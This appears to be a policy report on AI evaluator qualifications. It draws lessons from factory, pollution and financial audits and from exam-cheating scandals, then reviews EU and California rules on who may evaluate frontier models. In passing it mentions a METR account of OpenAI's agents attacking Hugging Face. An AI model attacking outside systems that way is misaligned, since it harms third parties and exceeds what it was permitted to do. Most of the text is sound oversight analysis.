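Large brands often use outside auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors used a common list of possible violations, such as child labour, blocked fire exits and pay below the minimum wage, and reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

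Every factory in the data had at least two audits, so Short and colleagues could compare what different teams reported about the same factory.

| Difference between audits | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The team's most highly trained member has taken one more of the company's courses | 0.14 more |
| The team is all women instead of all men | 0.35 more |
| A team member has audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
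| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer |
| A team member has a graduate degree | No detectable difference |
| More of the team has trained in the rules of a certification scheme | No detectable difference |

Experience also helped, but each additional year helped less. By the study's rounded coefficients, a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the company reported roughly 20% more violations than a team whose longest-serving member had one year. Another four years added only about 6%.

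The courses that made a difference taught parts of the job, such as how to detect a falsified payroll. This gives some support to the way employers like METR hire, which is to try applicants out on the work and not ask for a degree. But the finding about degrees is weak, because only 13% of the teams included anyone with a master's degree. The effect of training was also small. A team would need about seven more courses to report one more violation, and having the factory pay for the audit cancelled out the benefit of about four courses.

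Short and colleagues counted reported violations and had no independent measure of the real number. A team that reports more may be more observant or just stricter about trivial faults. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it probably did not send the best-trained teams to the worst factories, but the assignment was not random.

Some audits miss obvious violations. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, weeks after auditors had certified that it met a standard for working conditions. Locked emergency exits and barred windows, which the standard forbids, trapped some of the workers. The auditors may not have known how to find these violations, or may have preferred not to report them, and readers can't tell which from a clean report.

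### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment in India distinguished between the two explanations. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit. The auditors were well qualified on paper. Each team's four members needed degrees in relevant sciences, and the state regulator recertified the team every two years. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

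But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, went on hiring their own auditors. For the rest, the research team and the regulator changed four things:

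- The research team assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

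The colleges also repeated some readings at plants that had hired their own auditors, without warning the auditors. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings fell just below it. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report a false pass. The plants they audited responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts.

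The audit firms already knew how to measure pollution, and they did it more honestly when the plant no longer paid them and someone checked their work. Some firms worked under both arrangements at once, including 15 in the second year, and the difference remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

The experiment supports only the conclusion that certified skill does not make auditors' reports accurate when incentives work against accuracy. It does not show that skill is unimportant, because these auditors already had it. Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They think the changes depended on one another. For example, higher pay without checks would have left room for bribes, and checks would have done less if a reputation for leniency still brought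 in clients. The new arrangement was also expensive. The fee was nearly double what plants had been paying, and the repeat visits added to the cost.

### Inspecting US audit firms

For nearly 25 years, American accounting firms reviewed one another's audits of public companies. After a series of accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave this job to a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The Board annually inspects firms with at least 100 public-company clients and inspects smaller ones at least every three years, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026).

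DeFond and Lennox (2011) found in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* that more than 600 small audit firms then left this market. The firms that left were more likely than those that stayed to have avoided peer review or broken the Board's rules, and reviewers had judged them more harshly. Their former clients then became more likely to receive a "going concern" opinion, an auditor's warning that a company may not survive. DeFond and Lennox conclude that the inspections improved audits by driving out weak firms.

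The timing fits this explanation. *Local and Regional Audit Firms and the Market for SEC Audits* reports that 47 firms announced in 2002 and 2003 that they were giving up all such audits, compared with eight in the previous two years.

Whether the departing firms did worse audits is less certain. A firm that dislikes being reviewed might avoid peer review and then leave when inspections become compulsory, even if its audits are sound. *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, by Fargher, Jiang and Yu, instead examined how likely clients were to correct their accounts later, and how much managers had used discretionary adjustments, which can disguise a company's real earnings. On these measures, the firms that left were no worse than the small firms that replaced them. The studies agree that many small auditors left, but not that the remaining ones were better.

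Cosgrove and Niederjohn found that the Act also raised audit fees across all firms, by a similar amount whatever the size of the auditor. The supply of auditors may still be shrinking. According to a speech on the PCAOB's website, the number of registered US firms has fallen by nearly 20% since 2021, though this is a rough estimate by a critic of how the Board treats small firms.

### Cheating in professional examinations

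In 2022 the accounting firm EY agreed to pay $100 million, the largest penalty the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had ever imposed on an audit firm. According to the SEC's *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating* (2022), EY admitted that over several years a significant number of its audit staff had cheated on the ethics part of the examination for the US accounting licence, and on courses they needed to keep that licence. EY also admitted that during the investigation it had told the SEC it had no current problem with cheating, although it had already received a report of cheating.

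Bloomberg Tax's *EY Pays $100 Million SEC Fine Over CPA Ethics Exam Cheaters* (2022) reports that almost 50 EY employees shared answer keys to the ethics examination between 2017 and 2021, and that hundreds more cheated on continuing education courses. For those who cheated on the courses, a renewed licence was poor evidence that they had learned the material, though nobody has shown that they did worse audits. This matters for AI certificates because ISACA also relies on continuing education to renew its certificate for AI auditors.

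Practical examinations have a similar problem. In August 2020, files about two of CREST's examinations for penetration testers appeared on public websites, some of them from the security company NCC Group. The files included answers and step-by-step guides to practical exercises. Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data* quotes one note that offered a "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time". CREST suspended both examinations for up to a month while it reviewed them, according to The Register's *CREST cancels two UK infosec accreditation exams* (2020).

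*CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* (Muncaster, 2021) reports that an independent investigator identified 25 files of concern out of about 400. He concluded that some NCC Group staff and candidates had broken CREST's confidentiality rules on two occasions between 2012 and 2014, but found no evidence that any candidate had gained an advantage. CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible" and imposed new security requirements, but did not expel it.

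The Register's *CREST we are investigating NCC Group certification cheat sheet scandal* (2020) reports that CREST told its members it had retired the leaked exam material between June 2018 and July 2020. If both accounts are right, some of the material stayed in use for more than three years after someone wrote it down. A practical exam for evaluators would be at least as vulnerable to leaks, because once one candidate describes the fault hidden in a harness, the next only has to look for it. Examiners would need new tasks for nearly every sitting.

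The affair also involved a conflict of interest, because the chair of CREST's British branch was a director at NCC Group. He withdrew from the investigation, and CREST then had a panel of NCC Group's industry peers examine the findings and recommend what to do. Frontier evaluators on a similar panel would often know the people they were judging.

### Scholl and Freedman on licensed AI auditors

Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, wants governments to license independent verification organisations (IVOs). A California bill, SB 813, also provides for this. The policy analyst Keller Scholl describes and criticises the proposal in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. The government would decide what outcomes count as safe and license IVOs to check for them. AI developers could choose to have an IVO certify them and would receive some protection from lawsuits in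 return. An IVO that failed to secure the required outcomes could lose its licence.

Freedman argues that this arrangement would "insulate the facts" about a model from the political decision about what to do with them. Competition should also give each IVO a reason to get better at measuring safety.

Scholl expects IVOs to compete on speed and price instead. He compares them with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate bundles of loans, and could go to another agency if one would not give the top rating. The agencies had government approval, but an honest one would have lost business immediately. Any penalty for a bad rating was years away and too small to threaten the firm. Scholl thinks AI customers may not insist on strict checks either, because people other than the developer and the customer would bear much of the harm.

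Evidence from other fields supports much of this. Gujarat's auditors also had official approval and depended on the plants for work. Duflo and colleagues cite research on one credit-rating agency whose internal monitoring team judged loan bundles more accurately than the team that issued the ratings, so the agency could evidently have issued more accurate ratings than it did. In *The SEC's Enforcement Record against Auditors*, Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that between 1996 and 2009 the SEC was less likely to act against the largest audit firms, even after allowing for how serious the violation was. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that the PCAOB's inspectors may be under similar pressure to go easy on these firms.

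But having the client pay does not always make an audit unreliable. In the factory study, it reduced the number of reported violations by only 8%. One likely reason is that the brands usually decided which factories to audit and wanted the results so they could protect their reputations, whereas Gujarat's regulator trusted its audits so little that it barely reviewed them. A licensing scheme might therefore work better if the government or an insurer acted on the reports.

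Scholl considers assigning auditors at random, but objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to improve their methods. The Gujarat experiment partly addresses this objection, because its auditors could not compete for clients but the more accurate ones earned more in the second year. IVOs could also compete on accuracy if someone could measure it.

### What carries over to frontier evaluation

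In all these fields, the people who rely on a report cannot easily judge it. This is even harder in frontier evaluation, because the flaws in a badly elicited score may never be discovered, whereas a bad factory audit may come to light after a fire and a bad financial audit when the company collapses.

Clients can also influence evaluators in AI, through access to models as well as money. A developer can respond to an unwelcome report by giving the evaluator less time with its next model. A central fund like Gujarat's would not solve this unless evaluators also had a right to access.

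AI evaluation lacks settled methods like those used in the pollution audits in Gujarat. The colleges there measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors, with the same technology, so a large and repeated difference was good evidence of a false report. If a second team gets a much higher score from an AI model, the first team may have gone easy on the developer, or it may honestly have used a worse harness. A bonus for accuracy would therefore work best in tests on models with planted abilities, where the correct result is known.

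The other fields also have far more practitioners. When more than 600 small audit firms left the US market, other firms could take on their clients. Perhaps only two or three organisations could run a particular biological test on a frontier model. Assigning one of them at random, instead of letting the developer choose, would barely reduce the developer's influence, since it would soon know them all.

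Having many audits also helped to expose bad ones. Short and colleagues had thousands of audits, enough to detect a 4% effect from sending back the same auditor, and Gujarat's false readings stood out because so many fell just below the limit. A regulator with only a few evaluations of each model could not expect to see such patterns. It would need a second team to repeat individual evaluations, and that team would come from the same small pool of evaluators.

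## Who the law and the AI companies accept as a qualified evaluator

Neither the European Union nor California requires evaluators to prove their skill on a model before they can work. In the EU, AI companies choose their own outside evaluators, using criteria that most leading companies have agreed to follow. California will keep a register of auditors and give some a special status for expertise, but it has not yet decided what evidence it will accept. Where no such rules apply, companies can choose anyone.

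### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models for "systemic risks", such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. A company can decline to sign it, as Meta did, but must then show the European Commission that it complies by other means.

The appendices to the Code's Safety and Security chapter set out who should run the evaluations. A team has to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the particular risk. The Code gives three examples of suitable qualifications:

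- a PhD, peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent experience in research or engineering
- having designed an evaluation method for that risk that is widely used or has passed peer review
- three years of applied work in a relevant field, or comparable experience from a related field if the relevant one is new

An engineer without a degree could qualify through experience, and unlike under ISO/IEC 42006, nobody needs a record of management-system audits. A virologist could meet the criteria without having tested a model, but the Code applies them to the team as a whole, so colleagues have to supply the missing skills.

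For most new models, the company must also bring in outside evaluators. They must have "significant domain expertise" in the risk, be "technically skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations", and have sound information security. They must also agree to protect confidential information if the company requires it. These criteria describe the job much better than the syllabus of any AI audit certificate. The company decides whether an evaluator meets them. It must explain its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but the AI Office does not approve evaluators in advance.

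A company does not need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

This last exception matters because the field is so small. A company that set very strict requirements for evaluators would find fewer who met them, and might end up with no outside evaluation. Stricter requirements could therefore reduce scrutiny unless someone other than the company applies them.

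Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An outside evaluator that does poor work faces no fine under these rules, though it may lose the client.

### Experts who work for the Commission

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Some may come from the AI Act's scientific panel, up to 60 experts who advise the AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models. Panel members and anyone else the Commission appoints to evaluate a model must have scientific or technical expertise in AI, be independent of every AI provider, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

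The Commission chooses these experts, so the company under evaluation has no say in who counts as competent. But the Commission judges applicants mainly by their careers and publications, which are weak evidence of skill at elicitation. The conditions also mention expertise in AI but not in any particular danger. A toxicologist who had never worked on AI would struggle to meet them, even if the evaluation needed a toxicologist.

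The independence rule is also strict. An evaluator whose firm regularly sells tests to AI companies may not qualify, even though these firms employ many of the people with recent experience of unreleased models.

### Registration in California

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a register, and SB 813 creates a higher status for auditors with expertise in AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency will run both schemes.

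CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text of the law on registration. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without being on the register. To register, an auditor has to provide:

- its name and contact details
- the California laws under which it conducts audits
- any relevant certificates or accreditations it holds
- a description of its services, in no more than 500 words
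- its operating procedure, including the standards it uses and the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid

The law does not require the agency to test applicants or check that their procedures work. An auditor with no certificates to list can still register. The agency must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement by the state.

The law requires the people assigned to each audit to "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge and skills, including any specialised expertise. This standard suits a field where few people have every skill, but it leaves the auditor to judge its own team. The agency may investigate if someone reports a violation. It can remove an auditor from the register after giving the auditor a chance to correct or contest the problem, and it can refer the case to the Attorney General.

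Someone has to notice bad work before anyone can complain about it. A colleague of the evaluator may be best placed to notice a low token limit, and the law protects auditors' employees who report misconduct. Outsiders will often have little evidence, because the auditor gives its report to the company it audited and does not have to publish it. The report must at least describe the limits of the audit, including any serious gaps in access, so an evaluator who needed 20 days with a model but got four would have to tell the client in writing.

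The law has a separate rule for licensed accountants, which treats them as meeting its requirements on competence and independence if they follow their own profession's standards. Those standards require professional competence, so an accounting firm cannot properly accept work it is unable to do. But the state's accountancy board, which investigates complaints against accountants, has no obvious expertise in testing AI models.

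The register's biggest limit is that it applies only to covered AI audits, which assess the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Measuring how long a cyber task a model can complete is not in itself such an audit, so METR could probably keep publishing its time horizons without registering. The register would matter to METR if a company hired it to check compliance with a state safety law.

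The agency can close some of these gaps without new legislation, because AB 1405 lets it adopt further professional standards, including standards for competence. For example, it could require auditors who test models to take part in proficiency testing.

### What independence allows

AB 1405's rules on independence are more detailed than its rules on skill. An auditor cannot assess its own work, so a firm that built a developer's cyber tests could not audit them. It also cannot assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer with significant responsibility for the matter under audit.

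These rules leave most evaluators eligible. Someone who left an AI company two years ago can audit it, and so can someone who left last month after working on something unrelated. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit, but the final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. An evaluator who hopes to join the company still has a reason to be lenient, but a longer ban might have deterred some skilled people from becoming auditors.

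### Designation in California

SB 813 creates independent verification organisations (IVOs), which the state designates for "demonstrated expertise" in assessing AI risks (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). An applicant submits its qualifications, its proposed benchmarks and methods, and any documents the agency needs to check the application.

The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of a model and explain its methods, and whether it employs or engages people with "sufficient technical expertise". The law does not define "sufficient". The agency could accept doctorates and a list of past clients, or it could give every applicant a model altered to hide an ability and see who finds it. Only the test would show that applicants can do the work. The law does not rule this out, but other provisions make it more likely that the agency will rely on paperwork. It has to align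 its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and accept existing audits that meet the law's requirements. A law firm writing on Mondaq expects this to help organisations that have already had audits under ISO/IEC 42001.

AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies must sit on the working groups that advise the agency. They know what good elicitation looks like, and the agency's own staff may not. But the engineers' employers would benefit from lenient criteria, so the agency will need to take that into account when weighing the engineers' advice.

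An IVO can accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This stops the company from paying for a favorable result, but it can still hire someone else next time. The agency must also consider whether an IVO has any "operational or management dependence" on the company, which could hinder serious investigations. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) points out that METR relied on free model use from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident. If the agency treated such help as dependence, an IVO would have to pay for the model use itself or leave most of the transcripts unread.

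The agency must write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. The procedures must cover conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence. Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular over internet access might count as a cybersecurity lapse. A badly chosen harness might show a lack of competence, but the agency would need expert advice to recognise that the choice was bad.

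Lawmakers greatly reduced what an IVO's approval means. An early version of the bill would have had the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify that AI models posed an acceptable risk. Certification would have given the developer a defence against some lawsuits. Under a later version, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the other side proved otherwise. A California State Assembly committee described the IVOs in another version as "effectively super-auditors", who could judge whether a model went beyond the legal minimum. It also identified Freedman's nonprofit, Fathom, as the bill's sponsor.

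The final law certifies expertise but does not require IVOs to certify models. If someone sues a developer, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This weakens one of Scholl's objections, that developers would look for a lenient IVO to gain legal protection, because they would now gain much less. Developers might also not hire an IVO at all, because the law does not require them to.

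### When California's rules take effect

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the agency to work faster than the laws require. The dates below come from the laws and from the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the requirements and criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
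| Ban unregistered auditors from covered audits | 1 January 2029 | No change |

The order sets 1 December 2027 as the date for the register, so auditors will have about 13 months to register before the ban begins. The summary on Mondaq gives that date in one place but 1 May 2027 in another.

Neither the law nor the order sets a date for designating the first IVO. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The two deadlines it brought forward fall after Newsom leaves office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, could withdraw the order, but only the legislature could change the dates in the laws.

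### Proposals for a licence

The order also asked for advice on strengthening the state's AI laws. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November 2026. The agency prepared it after consulting the state's emergency services office and four experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

The report recommends independent testing of companies throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters, a nonprofit news organisation, reports that the state would license independent verification organisations (IVOs) and could revoke the licence of any that lacked enough independence or technical expertise. The state would also consider assigning IVOs to evaluations, so that companies no longer chose their own.

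These recommendations have no legal force, though legislators could propose bills based on them from 7 December 2026. Becerra promised to work quickly on incident reporting and on the state's power to shut down dangerous systems, but he did not mention licences in the statement that CalMatters quotes.

The agency's decisions about competence would matter far more if testing were compulsory. An organisation that fails to become an IVO under SB 813 can still test models, but under a licensing scheme it might lose most of its work. The state would need good evidence before revoking a licence for lack of expertise, and a proficiency test would be easier to defend than an official's opinion. If few organisations qualified, companies might have to wait for an evaluator before releasing a model, and the state would come under pressure to lower its standards.

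Having the state assign auditors to AI companies would address a problem that evaluators acknowledge. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. Gujarat's experience with pollution auditors suggests that assignment can help when combined with independent pay and checks on the auditors' work. The report also recommends funding CalCompute, a public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. This would make evaluations more expensive, though evaluators could benefit if CalCompute gave them cheap computing power.

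Other states have so far copied a different part of California's approach. SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how far they used outside evaluators. It does not define who is qualified to be an evaluator, so a company can fully disclose its use of them without giving readers any way to tell whether they were good. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

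### Selection by the companies

The White House document of September 2026 does not define the "external auditor or evaluator" that companies agreed to work with. A company could satisfy the wording by working with a specialist in biological tests, an accounting firm or a consultancy that has never tested a frontier model. Because the commitment is voluntary, nobody can penalise the company for choosing badly.

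In November 2026 OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit, builds tools for understanding how models behave. Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

Each has a record that outsiders can examine, which is better evidence of skill than an AI audit certificate. METR had recently published an unflattering account of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI's willingness to work with METR again is some evidence that it did not want only friendly assessors.

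OpenAI's four outside assessors have overlapping skills, and none of them specialises in biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI has used SecureBio for biological tests. A reader who knows only that there are four assessors may wrongly assume that they cover every serious danger.

Anthropic's 2025 investment in Goodfire raises another question about independence, because Anthropic is one of OpenAI's main competitors. Most rules on conflicts of interest aim to stop assessors from being too kind to a client, while an investment like this could give an assessor a reason to be too harsh on its investor's rivals. The stake may be too small to matter, and there is no sign that it has influenced Goodfire's work. But California's agency will have to decide whether an IVO must disclose such links, since almost every specialist in this field has some connection to an AI company.

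AI companies can usually tell a skilled evaluator from a weak one because their own staff run similar tests. A state agency would have to hire or borrow people who have that knowledge. But the same knowledge would also help a company identify an evaluator who was unlikely to find anything.

| Arrangement | Whom it covers | Evidence of competence | Who judges | Penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
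| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluators of the most capable models | Expertise in the risk and experience of testing models | The AI company, which explains its choice to the AI Office | None for the evaluator, though the company risks a fine under the AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Experts who evaluate models for the Commission | Scientific or technical expertise in AI | The Commission | The Commission can stop appointing them | Since August 2026 |
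| California's AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | Certificates and procedures that the auditor lists | The auditor, unless someone complains | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General | Register due by 1 December 2027, compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| California's SB 813 | Auditors who want IVO status | Qualifications, methods and staff with "sufficient technical expertise" | The Government Operations Agency | Suspension or loss of IVO status | Criteria due by 1 May 2027 |
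| California's November 2026 proposals | Licensed IVOs | Technical expertise, not yet defined | The state | Loss of the licence | Not law |
| White House document | "External auditor or evaluator" | None specified | The AI company | None | Signed in September 2026 |

### Who else could decide

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new federal body that would set minimum standards for auditors, accredit them, and assign them to AI companies. Developers who opted in would pay fees to fund the system. Because the body would assign the jobs, auditors would not need to please developers to get work.

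The Federation exaggerates slightly when it says that AI safety claims rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they selected. The British and American government institutes also test models, a recent example being the Chinese model Kimi K3. Still, the institutes cannot test everything, and most private evaluators do depend on developers for access.

The clearinghouse would have less influence if the companies that most needed a strict auditor did not opt in. The Federation also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less expert, and that this is a reason to rely on private auditors under government oversight. But the clearinghouse, which would decide who may test models, would itself be a federal body, so political pressure could weaken it too.

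The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, focuses on the conditions for a good evaluation, and its AEF-1 standard covers such things as independence, access and transparency. An evaluator can use the standard to refuse a job that allows too little time, and a reader can use it to spot a report produced under poor conditions. Meeting the standard does not show that the evaluators were skilled. The Forum could add a standard for competence, and its members know the work as well as anyone. But they would be writing the test for their own competitors, and a newcomer with different methods might reasonably doubt that it would be judged fairly.

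The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, favours grading audits. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, auditors examine a company's systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they check continuously and could detect deception by the company. A regulator could use the level to judge how far to rely on an audit's conclusions, which a simple pass would not show. Grading would also prevent a brief review from passing as a thorough one.

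An assurance level is no substitute for assessing the auditors' competence, because auditors with excellent access can still choose a poor harness. Higher levels demand more skill, since auditors have to test the company's claims themselves. Someone would still have to decide which organisations could conduct an audit at each level.

Any accrediting body would need assessors who could recognise good elicitation, and even METR struggles to hire enough of these people. A public body would probably pay less than METR does. It might have to borrow assessors from the organisations it accredits, and then keep them from judging their own employers or those employers' closest rivals.
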